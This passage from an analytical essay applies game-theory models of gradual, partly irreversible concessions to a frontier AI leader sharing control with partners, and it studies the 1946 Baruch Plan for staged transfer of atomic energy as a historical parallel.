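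The usual repair is to forgive some defections. *Generous tit-for-tat* always answers cooperation with cooperation but also cooperates after a set proportion of defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Molander's formula for the largest proportion a player can forgive without making occasional cheating profitable. With the usual payoffs it is one third. (The entry's figure of 25 per cent appears to be a slip.) A single defection gains the cheat 2, and if the opponent punishes two thirds of defections, the expected loss is two thirds of 3, which is also 2.

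Using the formulas in *Direct Reciprocity*, if each player's move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, two players using ordinary tit-for-tat get an average payoff of 2.25. Two who forgive a third of defections average about 2.97, recovering nearly all of the payoff lost to these errors.

However, Molander's limit holds only if the players value the future as much as the present. When they value it less, future punishment deters them less, so they can safely forgive less. With a discount factor of 0.8, the limit falls from one third to one sixth. At 2/3, the lowest discount factor that sustains tit-for-tat, the limit is zero, and any forgiveness invites abuse. A leader that expects to widen its lead over its partners may be in roughly this position.

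Better information is an alternative to forgiveness. In one tournament with a 10 per cent error rate, tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row did better, as did two that estimated how responsive the opponent was. The encyclopedia also describes a model by Sugden in which a player who knows it defected by mistake can atone by cooperating more afterwards. For a leader, this could mean reporting an outage promptly and extending the partners' access to compensate.

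### Conceding without an answer

If both sides begin by defecting and then play tit-for-tat, they will keep defecting. Osgood's initiator would break this pattern by making several concessions before the other side responded. The payoffs above give an idea of how much it could lose by doing so.

Suppose the initiator's discount factor is 0.9 and the other side responds only after three unanswered steps. The initiator loses 1 on each unanswered step, because it gets 0 when it could have had 1, for a discounted total of about 2.7. If the other side then cooperates for good, the initiator gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round, a gain worth about 14.6 when discounted to the start. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a response is better than about 19 per cent. With a discount factor of 2/3, the initiator loses 2.1 and the later gain is worth only 1.8, so it should not try even if a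 response is certain. GRIT therefore requires more patience than tit-for-tat does.

A rival that knows three concessions are coming regardless does best to collect all three before reciprocating, since its payoff is 5 each time instead of 3. This is a good reason to follow Osgood's advice to keep the early steps small and hard to predict. The initiator may also be wise not to announce how long it will keep conceding without a response.

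### Experiments on starting small

If small steps work, people who start with low stakes should later cooperate better than people who start with high ones. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this by randomly assigning subjects to three treatments. Some groups faced high stakes from the beginning, some had low stakes for a few periods and then jumped to high ones, and some had stakes that started low and rose gradually. The groups whose stakes rose gradually coordinated most successfully once the stakes were high.

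The groups that jumped had also started small, so a good start is evidently not enough. This suggests that people treat a sudden increase as a different kind of decision, which bears on the worry that a leader might keep nine small promises and break a large one. But the experiment concerned a coordination problem, in which people generally want to contribute if they expect the others to, and the obstacle is doubt about whether they will. A leader that would prefer to keep everything is a harder case. *One Step at a Time* (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015), the registry entry for the same study, also presents gradualism as a substitute for communication and feedback where these are missing or limited. Governments can talk to each other and sometimes inspect each other, so gradualism might help them less.

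Two related studies used a prisoner's dilemma, in which players do have a reason to exploit each other. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had subjects play the game twice and varied how a fixed total stake was split between the two rounds. *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) compared splits that the players chose with splits set for them. The theory behind both studies assumes that some people, though not all, will cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to do the same. Under this theory, the second round should be larger than the first, but not too much larger.

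The first step can be too small as well as too large. If 1 per cent of the money is at stake in the first round, a player who means to cheat can cooperate at almost no cost and then cheat for the other 99 per cent in the second. If half is at stake in the first round, a player who would like to cooperate but has doubts may not dare to. According to *Starting Small* (2016), an earlier version of the 2018 paper, players found the best division by themselves and gained more from it than players did when the experimenters imposed the same division. The other player may learn something from the choice of a modest start, which would be an argument for letting the leader and its partners negotiate the size of each step.

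### What a cheap step reveals

The 1 per cent case illustrates the main objection to starting small. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. But a step small enough to feel safe to an honest but nervous leader will usually feel safe to a dishonest one too.

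*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each player is either *benign* or *hostile*, and neither knows which the other is. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation, worth 2, to exploiting a cooperator, worth 1. A hostile player gets 2 from exploiting a cooperator and 1 from mutual cooperation. Both kinds get 0 if neither player cooperates and −1 if the other exploits them. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a factor that makes the stakes smaller or larger.

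These payoffs determine how large the first step has to be. Let *a* be the multiplier and *t* the chance that the other player is benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign loses *a* in the first round, whichever kind of opponent it meets. If the opponent is benign, the pretence works, and the hostile player gains 2 by exploiting that opponent in the second round. The average second-round gain from pretending is therefore 2*t*, so the first step exposes hostile players only if *a* is at least 2*t*.

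The first-round stake *a* also has an upper limit. A benign player who cooperates in the first round loses *a* if the other player is hostile. If the other is benign, the player gains *a*, plus 2 in the second round because the two have now recognised each other. A benign player will therefore take the risk if *a*(1 − 2*t*) is at most 2*t*.

| Chance that the other side is benign | Smallest first step that exposes a hostile player | Largest first step a benign player will risk |
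|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% of the second | 25% of the second |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 200% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | No limit |

Kydd drew an optimistic conclusion from the model, which is that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. The table bears this out, although the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. It is much less encouraging about small steps. Even at one chance in ten, the first step has to be a fifth as large as the one it prepares for. At one in three it has to be two thirds as large. If the later step is control over a frontier AI project, a month's access to a running model comes nowhere near that. (The model has only two rounds and treats the players alike, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for a real handover.)

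Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions. The computer paired the subjects at random, assigned each one a benign or hostile type, and told them the probability that their opponent was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). The first-round stakes varied from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. After the first round, each subject guessed the opponent's type and earned 50 cents if correct.

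Cooperation at low stakes was indeed weak evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but they did so much less often than predicted. At best, just over 40 per cent of these pairs ended up cooperating across all levels of trust, and 54 per cent when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

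Excessive caution seems to explain much of this. When benign players should have cooperated in the first round, 43 per cent did not, and those players also judged their opponents less accurately. Officials with more experience and better advice might do better than students, but they would also have more to lose, which might make them even more cautious.

Defenders of gradualism can reply that the steps should grow as trust does. Growing steps give both sides more reason to cooperate for the time being. A player with a discount factor of 0.6 would cheat if all the steps were the same size. If each step is 20 per cent larger than the last, the player cooperates, because a single defection would gain it 2 now but lose it 3 × 1.2 × 0.6, or 2.16, in the next round.

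But an exploiter who expects a larger step next time has the same reason to wait, so its good behaviour in the meantime reveals little. Suppose the partners think there is a one-in-three chance that the leader is benign, and that a hostile leader would take each small step with 90 per cent probability. After the leader has taken nine steps, they should put the chance that it is benign at 56 per cent. If a hostile leader were certain to take all nine, their estimate should remain one in three.

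*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds the same tension in a formal model. A state that reciprocates strictly gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, which makes their cooperation less informative. If it reciprocates less strictly, it learns more from what others do but gets less cooperation from hostile states. This is a point in favour of GRIT, because a partner who answers a concession when the next one would have come anyway reveals more about itself than one who answers under threat of losing the next one.

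The partners do not need to know what kind of leader they are dealing with if either side can withdraw the steps it takes. A hostile leader may share this month's revenue only to get next month's chips, but the partners still receive the revenue. However, they may mistake a long record of such exchanges for proof of good character, when it shows only that the leader has not yet had enough to gain from cheating.

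## What changes when a step cannot be taken back?

A player using tit-for-tat punishes a defection by withdrawing its own cooperation, but it cannot withdraw a training method it has already disclosed. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, worked out how much two players can cooperate when neither can take back a concession. One of their examples is disarmament between warring parties, because complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild once destroyed.

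In their model, two players with identical payoffs each choose a level of cooperation in every round. They can keep or raise their level but never lower it. Each player gains when the other's level rises and loses when its own does, so each would prefer that only the other cooperate. Each can see all of the other's past choices, and there is no final round.

When steps cannot be taken back, a party that cheats can do less harm because it cannot withdraw what it has already given. The victim cannot withdraw its concessions either, so its harshest punishment is to stop making new ones. Lockwood and Thomas describe this as punishing with the loss of carrots instead of with sticks.

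The threat of losing future concessions deters a player only if it still expects some. If both sides planned to give everything in the first round, each would hold back, because it would receive the other's concession anyway and have nothing further to lose. They therefore have to proceed gradually, a point that Lockwood and Thomas trace to Schelling. They also never quite finish, because neither side would take a final step after which nothing was left to withhold.

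### How large can each step be?

As a simple example of how quickly the two sides can proceed, suppose they give simultaneously in each round. For each unit given, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. The discount factor (δ in the formulas for tit-for-tat) is *d*, and each step is *r* times the size of the last.

If the current step is *x* units, withholding it saves *cx*. The other side then stops for good, so the cheat loses a net gain of *b* − *c* on every later unit. Discounted to the present, the later steps come to *x*(*rd* + *r*²*d*² + …) units, or *x* × *rd*/(1 − *rd*). Giving is at least as good as withholding if

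(*b* − *c*) × *rd*/(1 − *rd*) ≥ *c*, which simplifies to *r* ≥ *c*/(*bd*).

The next step a player receives, discounted by one round, must be worth at least as much to that player as what it gives up in the current step.

With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, *r* must be at least 0.53. The fastest schedule has steps of about 47, 25, 13 and 7 per cent of the total, and so on. If the total is 100 units, a player who withholds the first 47 saves 47. The discounted net gain from all the later steps is also 47, so the player is just willing to give. The steps never end, but the two sides have handed over 92 per cent of the total after four steps and 99.8 per cent after ten.

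The fastest schedule depends heavily on how much the receiver values each unit and how patient the two sides are.

| Value to the receiver for each 1 it costs the giver | Discount factor | Smallest *r* | First step | Handed over after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 79% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 47% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 52% |
| 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 16% | 50% |
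| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 | None | None |

In the last row, cooperation fails completely. Because the total is finite, the steps have to shrink, so *r* must be below 1. This is possible only if the discount factor is above *c*/*b*. Lockwood and Thomas find the same threshold in the version of their model where every unit has the same cost and benefit. The players approach full cooperation if the discount factor is above the threshold, and otherwise they do not take even a small first step.

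This result is worrying for a handover of power, because if the two sides care mainly about their relative strength, one side's gain is close to the other's loss. If each unit were worth only 1.05 to the receiver for every 1 the giver lost, even a discount factor of 0.95 would be too low. Partners might gain far more, however, from a medical or scientific use of the leader's models than the leader loses by sharing them.

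The fastest schedule also leaves no room for error, because it keeps both sides exactly indifferent between giving and withholding. With *r* = 0.8 in the main example, the first step is only 20 per cent, but a player who withholds it saves 20 and loses about 63. A leader and its partners would probably want a margin like this, because they would have only rough estimates of each other's costs and patience, which might change during the handover.

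Governments would also be more likely to take turns making concessions than to make them at the same time. According to Lockwood and Thomas, this makes little difference if the players are patient. In the version of the game with constant costs and benefits, patient players get nearly the same payoffs from taking turns as from moving together.

### Why cooperation can stop short

The illustration assumes that the giver loses as much, and the receiver gains as much, from the last unit as from the first. Usually the two sides would start with exchanges that bring large gains for small losses, and later ones would be less attractive. Lockwood and Thomas's main result covers this case. If payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, without kinks or jumps, cooperation converges to a level strictly below the *efficient* level, the one with the highest joint payoff.

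The condition on *r* helps explain why. Close to the efficient level, the giver loses almost as much from a little more cooperation as the receiver gains, so *c*/*b* approaches 1. A player who withholds still avoids the full loss but gives up only tiny future gains. Once *c*/*b* is larger than *d*, each step would have to be larger than the one before, and the two sides would soon run out of things to give. Cooperation therefore levels off where *c*/*b* equals *d*. This is below the efficient level if the players discount the future even slightly.

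In one of the paper's examples, a player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own level. The efficient level is 1, and the highest level the players can approach equals their discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.8, they begin at 0.4, reach 0.5 in the second round and about 0.69 in the tenth, and keep getting closer to 0.8.

At 0.8, each player gets 0.48 per round, compared with 0.50 at the efficient level. The loss is small because the missing fifth is the least valuable part of the exchange. In a handover, the missing part might be the most valuable. For example, nine tenths of a training method could be nearly useless to partners who cannot work out the rest.

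Lockwood and Thomas give an example of such a jump in value. Each player pays 0.5 for each unit of its own cooperation and receives 1 for each unit of the other's, but the benefit jumps from 1 to 2 if the other's level reaches 1. Full cooperation would give each player 1.5 per round. Neither will take the step to full cooperation, so even extremely patient players get no more than about 0.5. Dividing a handover into steps is therefore much less useful if most of its value comes with the last step.

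Without such a jump, several things can reduce or remove the shortfall. One is constant costs and benefits, as in the illustration, provided the players are patient enough. When payoffs are smooth, some gap always remains, but it shrinks towards zero as players become more patient and the discount factor approaches 1. More frequent rounds have the same effect if checks keep pace. The parties could also agree on a ceiling below the efficient level, and sufficiently patient players can get as close to that ceiling as they like.

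The most useful exception for a handover is partial reversibility. In an earlier version of the paper, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) let each player take back a small percentage of its cooperation each round. This makes cheating more profitable but also lets the victim punish more severely. They show that the second effect is stronger when the percentage is small. The players can then reach a higher level of cooperation, and with constant costs and benefits they can finish in a limited number of rounds.

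Even a little reversibility can make a large difference. In the illustration, suppose that the losses and gains from each concession are spread evenly over all later rounds, and that each side can withdraw 6 per cent of what remains in every round. The two sides could then concede everything at the start, because a side that cheated would gradually lose what it had gained. AI models might lose their value in a similar way as they age, once a leader stops sending new ones.

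### The problem of the last step

A schedule with a fixed, known end has a more serious problem, because the leader has less to lose by cheating as the end approaches. In the invented example, the leader and its partners divided a project worth 100 into ten parts. By cheating on one part, the leader would gain 4 at once and lose 1 for each part still to come. At the seventh part only three remain, so the leader would cheat, gaining 4 and losing 3.

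The partners can foresee this and will not contribute to the seventh part. The sixth then becomes the last, and the leader has no reason to share that one either, since the partners are about to stop anyway. The partners will therefore not contribute to the sixth part, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier part. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. It leads to no cooperation, even though both sides would have gained from all ten parts.

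One solution is to leave the number of steps open. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) assumes that the relationship may break down at random after any round. It will almost certainly end at some point, but nobody can identify the last step in advance and refuse to take it. This works because there is always some prospect of another round. The risk of breakdown does not itself help, and a higher risk reduces what the two sides can achieve. In a handover, the parties could agree on a rule for the size of the next step without agreeing on how many steps there will be.

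Reputation can also protect the last step, if cheating would damage a party's dealings with others. In the main example, about 8 per cent of the total remains after four steps. If each side would lose at least 8 units elsewhere by cheating, they can hand over all the rest in a fifth step. Because the steps shrink, a fairly modest penalty is therefore enough to complete the process, though the penalty would have to grow as fast as the project's value until the end.

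The parties could also keep exchanging benefits after the last irreversible step. For example, the partners might keep supplying chips and researchers while the leader keeps sending new models. Cheating on the last disclosure of a secret would then still have consequences, because the other side could end the exchange. This works only if the leader still needs what the partners supply.

An endless series of shrinking steps also requires each side to detect very small differences in what the other has given. *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) shows that in a similar model with irreversible contributions, an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise in what the players observe makes cooperation impossible.

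People may be more forgiving than the players in this model. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, tested both problems in a laboratory game where people contributed to a shared good. Imperfect monitoring persistently reduced contributions because it made it harder for people to cooperate only if others did. Irreversibility lowered contributions in the early rounds and made any initial gap between the two players last. A leader that begins too cautiously might therefore find it hard to correct the imbalance later.

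### Should the steps grow or shrink?

Steps that grow with trust are risky at the end. If each of ten steps is 20 per cent larger than the one before, the first is about 4 per cent of the total and the last is about 20 per cent. The leader would be most tempted to renege at the last step, when it had no future steps to lose.

A shrinking schedule has the opposite problem. In the main example, each side has to hand over 47 per cent in the first round, before it has learned anything about the other. A nervous but honest leader would probably refuse. This problem does not arise in Lockwood and Thomas's model, because the players know each other's payoffs.

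One compromise is to put the largest step in the middle. With the same costs, benefits and discount factor, the steps could be 5, 10, 20, 31, 16, 9 and 4 per cent of the total, followed by ever smaller ones. Both sides always do at least as well by giving as by withholding, and an honest party risks only 5 per cent in the first round. The early steps could be reversible, such as access to running models, which each side could keep providing and later threaten to withdraw.

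The compromise does not remove the risk from a hostile leader. A leader that cares less about its partners' contributions than they believe could take the first three steps and then keep the 31 per cent. If the partners are very unsure of the leader, they should make the middle steps smaller and accept a slower handover.

### When only the leader gives something irreversible

A handover would probably be less symmetrical than these examples. The leader would give knowledge it could not take back. Its partners might have little knowledge of comparable value, so they would have to offer money, restraint (such as not running a rival programme) or recognition of the leader's position. They could later stop providing most of these.

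In Pitchford and Snyder's model, a seller makes investments that it cannot undo, and a buyer gets the full benefit whether or not it pays. No contract can force the buyer to pay or the seller to invest. If the seller had to invest everything at once, it would invest nothing. In the gradual version, the seller makes a small investment, the buyer reimburses it, and they repeat this for as long as the relationship lasts. The buyer pays because the seller would otherwise stop investing.

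The steps have to shrink here too, because the buyer has less to lose as less investment remains to be made. In an example with a 10 per cent chance of breakdown after each round, the efficient total investment is 1. The first instalment is 0.20, and the next four are about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. If the relationship lasts five rounds, the seller has invested just under half the efficient total, but the two sides have obtained 91 per cent of the possible gain. Even if the relationship never broke down, the total would not exceed 0.81. This shortfall disappears only as the chance of breakdown approaches zero.

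Venture capital works differently, as Pitchford and Snyder point out. An investor who finances a company in stages can build up collateral, which improves the investor's bargaining position and allows the instalments to eventually grow and end. A leader gains no collateral by disclosing its methods, but its partners could provide some by leaving money or chips with a neutral third party until the handover was complete.

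*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) studies a case even closer to a handover, in which an expert teaches a novice who has no money. The novice can leave at any time and use what it has learned, but it stays and pays because it expects to learn more. Garicano and Rayo suggest that this also describes some international joint ventures, in which a local partner could set up on its own but would miss out on later technology.

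The expert's best plan begins with a gift of knowledge, since the novice has nothing to give in return until it has learned enough to produce something. In the published version of *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) calculate that the gift should let the novice produce 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the efficient output. The novice then works in exchange for the rest of the knowledge. As it becomes more productive, it gives up more by handing over its output, so each transfer after the gift has to be larger than the last, and the expert finishes in a limited time.

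This looks much better for the partners than an endless series of shrinking steps, but it depends on two favourable assumptions. The expert and the novice can exchange knowledge for cash on the spot, so neither has to trust the other to complete the last exchange. In the basic model, the expert also loses nothing by teaching. A leader might be able to arrange something like a spot exchange through a third party, but it would give up part of its lead with every transfer, and it may not think any sum of money is enough to compensate for that.

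The partners lose little by giving recognition, but for the same reason it is a weak incentive for the leader to part with something valuable. The partners' restraint may matter more to the leader, but its own transfers make that restraint harder to maintain. A partner that has learned the leader's methods can build a rival programme more easily, so it gives up more by not building one. It will hold back for the sake of further transfers only while they are worth more to it than a rival programme, and each transfer leaves the leader with less to offer.

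## What happened when the United States offered to hand over atomic energy by stages?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to give them up and to transfer the plants and knowledge used to make them to an international authority, one stage at a time. This is the closest case to a technology leader planning its own handover. The talks ran from June 1946 to November 1949, but the first stage never began.

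The idea of stages came before the plan. On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Their declaration asked the commission to work "by separate stages", each of which would create the confidence needed for the next (Truman Library, 1945). They suggested starting with exchanges of scientists and scientific information, then compiling full knowledge of the world's raw materials. This resembles Schelling's advice to practise on minor matters first. The three governments would share basic science at once with any country that reciprocated, but would withhold industrial methods, many of which could also be used to make bombs, until there were "effective enforceable safeguards" against misuse.

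American policy was less settled than the declaration suggests. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Secretary of State James Byrnes said in October that he would urge Truman to procrastinate. Byrnes did not ask for a policy paper until 3 November. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research, wrote it, proposing three stages of cooperation. The outgoing Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, wanted to approach Moscow sooner. He argued in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that it mattered less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or in twenty than whether it was a willing partner by then.

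The Soviet Union accepted the wording about stages at a conference in Moscow that December. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) says the Soviets did so mainly because the Western powers agreed to tie the new commission closely to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

### The schedule in the Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson of the State Department led the committee that prepared the American position. It relied on five consultants, among them David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material. Countries could still do safe research themselves. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone would know, and the consultants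 thought that government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

The fourth section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, separates transition steps that the plan fixes from those that governments would have to negotiate. The main fixed step was control of raw materials, which had to come first because the authority could not do the rest of its work without it. The authority would also need its own laboratories early on. Nearly everything else was negotiable, including when the authority would take over the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and the stocks of bombs and bomb material.

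The consultants thought the timing of these later steps would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work. They may have been right about the engineering, but as a result the report left out when the American monopoly would end, which was what the Soviet Union most wanted to know.

Knowledge and physical facilities had to be handed over differently. Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) describes at least four points at which the United States would disclose information, and a separate sequence for transferring control of the facilities.

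| Stage | What the United States would disclose | What the authority would control |
|---|---|---|
| UN discussions | Enough science to judge the proposals | Nothing |
| Governments set up the authority | Most of the remaining science | Raw materials |
| The authority is ready for industrial production | Production know-how | Production plants |
| The authority is ready to research explosives | How to build a bomb | Explosives |

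The United States could not take back a disclosure, so the committee tried to estimate how much time the first one would save another country in building a bomb. It thought that a country able to build one in five years might save as much as a year, and that a slower programme would gain very little. The consultants also compared the information they wanted to release with a secret list from December 1945. In that list, seven scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, had sorted the project's secrets into those to publish immediately, those to publish eventually, and those to keep until there was international control. The opening disclosures included about a third of the second group and nothing from the third.

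Plants and stockpiles take years to move or duplicate, so the United States could give them up on a schedule. If the plan collapsed during the transfer, enough of them would remain on American soil to keep the country ahead. The report states twice that the United States would then be in a "favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons. By the end, the authority would have spread its plants and stocks among several countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing those within its reach.

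The promise of a favourable position was meant to reassure Americans, but it gave Soviet readers a reason to worry. If the United States could recover the plants at any time during the transition, it could also back out of the handover. Its early disclosures could not be undone but were small, while its large physical transfers could in practice be reversed until late in the process.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have had to make an important irreversible concession near the beginning. A survey of raw materials meant letting foreigners into the country to find its uranium, and Moscow could not take back what they learned. Wu reports a view that the Soviet government feared these visitors would discover strong points to attack and weaknesses to exploit. The consultants had a good technical reason for starting with uranium and do not seem to have chosen this order to gain an advantage,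 but it still required the weaker side to give up much of its secrecy while the stronger side kept its bombs.

### The quarrel over stages

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages. According to Wu, in their first draft they wrote only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Bush, Acheson, the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, all wanted them to write more about the stages.

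Bush worried that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior, because the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of other countries' good faith, and would have gone no further with a country that failed it. He also expected crises with Moscow over unrelated matters, any of which might wreck the plan halfway through. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show Americans where they would stand if somebody double-crossed them.

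The consultants agreed that the transfer had to be orderly, and they had no illusions about the Soviet Union. They objected to a detailed schedule on tactical grounds, because they thought it would write distrust into the opening offer and make the plan look like an American product that others could only accept or refuse. They preferred to let the stages emerge from the negotiations. They eventually agreed to add a section in a "speculative way", partly because they expected somebody else to write it if they did not.

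Bush also argued that clearly defined stages would make the plan easier for other countries to accept. Wu suggests he was thinking of their confidence that the United States would give up its monopoly. This purpose conflicts with Acheson's and Groves's, because a leader that wants insurance will keep its options open and put off the dangerous steps, but its partners can't be assured unless they know when those steps will come.

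The compromise favoured insurance. Acheson's letter says that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but that the plan should not be read as requiring this "at the outset or at any specific time". The letter was public, and Soviet diplomats used it. More than three years into the talks, according to a United Nations record, a delegate complained that the Soviet representative had once again quoted it out of context.

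### Two plans in opposite orders

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority full information on producing atomic energy. It would do this once the countries had agreed on an "adequate" system of control, put it into "effective operation" and set up punishments for violators. He did not define either term. The authority's charter was to fix the stages or provide a way to move from one to the next, but he suggested no dates.

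Baruch also said that a country needed "more than words" before it gave up winning weapons, an argument the Soviet Union could have made about the weapons it was trying to build.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a news report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws to punish violators within six months, with a system of control to come afterwards. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself acknowledged that nobody could guarantee a second agreement.

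Gromyko's plan had the dates that Baruch's lacked, but almost no way to check compliance. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he wanted each state to punish violators within its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that prohibitions alone had failed before. Thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, but all the major states kept researching them and held large stocks.

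In July, Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Taken literally, this condition was impossible to meet. Truman himself had said in the November declaration that no system of safeguards could provide an effective guarantee against a nation bent on aggression. His remark to Baruch may have meant only that the United States should be careful, but a Soviet reader would have had reason to doubt that it would ever give up its atomic weapons.

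In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman that summer, Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace (1946) called for a treaty with a "definite sequence of events" for establishing international control. He also listed American actions that made the offer look insincere, including continued bomb production, new long-range bombers and the atomic tests at Bikini, which began less than a month after Baruch's speech. Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reports that he thought an accord worth seeking even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it reached atomic equality. Truman asked him to resign that September, after Wallace had made his disagreement public.

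The UN commission approved the American approach on December 30 or 31, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan, sent the matter back for more work. In 1947 the delegates could not agree on a definition of "destruction". The Soviet Union wanted an explicit commitment to destroy finished and unfinished weapons. The Americans replied that the real danger was the nuclear fuel inside them, which both sides wanted to keep for peaceful use. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons.

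The Americans were right that the United States could rebuild its bombs if it dismantled them but kept the fuel. Dismantling them within three months, as the Soviet plan required, would therefore still have been reversible without some control over the fuel, and the Soviet Union wanted to leave that control until later.

By May 1948 the commission had given up. In its third report, it repeated word for word what it had said about stages in the first, and added that more detail would be useless until governments agreed on the principles of control. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the talks ended that November.

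### Why did the talks fail?

The order of steps was an obvious obstacle to agreement, but not the only one. Bechhoefer's history of the talks, which Wu quotes, calls the timing of the bombs' elimination "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the two sides. But the dispute continued after Moscow gave way on this point. An American government chronology in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD says that, in January 1952, the Soviet Union proposed that prohibition and control take effect simultaneously. It still wanted to limit the control body's right to interfere. By then, however, the Soviet Union had its own bomb and could be more flexible about the American ones.

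Inspection was probably a bigger obstacle. Most of the commission wanted inspectors to have unhindered access to the territory of every participating country. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared facilities but refused to host permanent inspectors, and its proposals barely covered secret facilities. If inspectors had no way to find these, a rival could have built new bombs while the United States destroyed its own.

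The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, and according to the chronology at ICAAD, Moscow insisted on keeping a veto over any system of control.

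Baruch wanted to remove that veto when the Council voted on punishing violators. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed putting sanctions in the plan because they thought sanctions were unworkable. The United States had also supported the veto when the UN Charter was drafted, partly because it did not want others to send American troops into action without its consent. Bechhoefer thought Baruch's demand gave the Soviet Union "the wrong reason" to oppose the plan, because it turned an argument about atomic control into one about the whole post-war settlement. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote, and American negotiators missed the chance to find out which. The dispute over the veto made agreement harder, but the two sides would still have disagreed about inspectors and bombs without it.

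Stalin may have intended to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko recalling, four decades later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If Gromyko was right, no rearrangement of the stages would have saved the plan. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin may therefore have refused partly because he didn't believe the American promise, in which case the vague schedule did matter. A cautious government would also have wanted a crash programme while it waited to see whether the offer was genuine.

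Americans also had reasons not to regret the failure. Bechhoefer argued that by January 1947 the US army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked", which might explain why its negotiators were so vague about the stages. Many Americans also overestimated their lead. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) reports that Groves expected the Soviet Union to need another one or two decades to build a bomb. Baruch came to believe that the United States could get what it wanted by insisting, since "we've got it and they haven't".

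The plan seems most likely to have failed because Stalin was determined to have a bomb, with inspection the most serious obstacle in the talks. The order of steps was probably not decisive, but the American schedule made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse. It could oppose the plan by asking when the United States would give up its bombs, and the United States had no answer that would have made the refusal embarrassing.

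### A last step without a date

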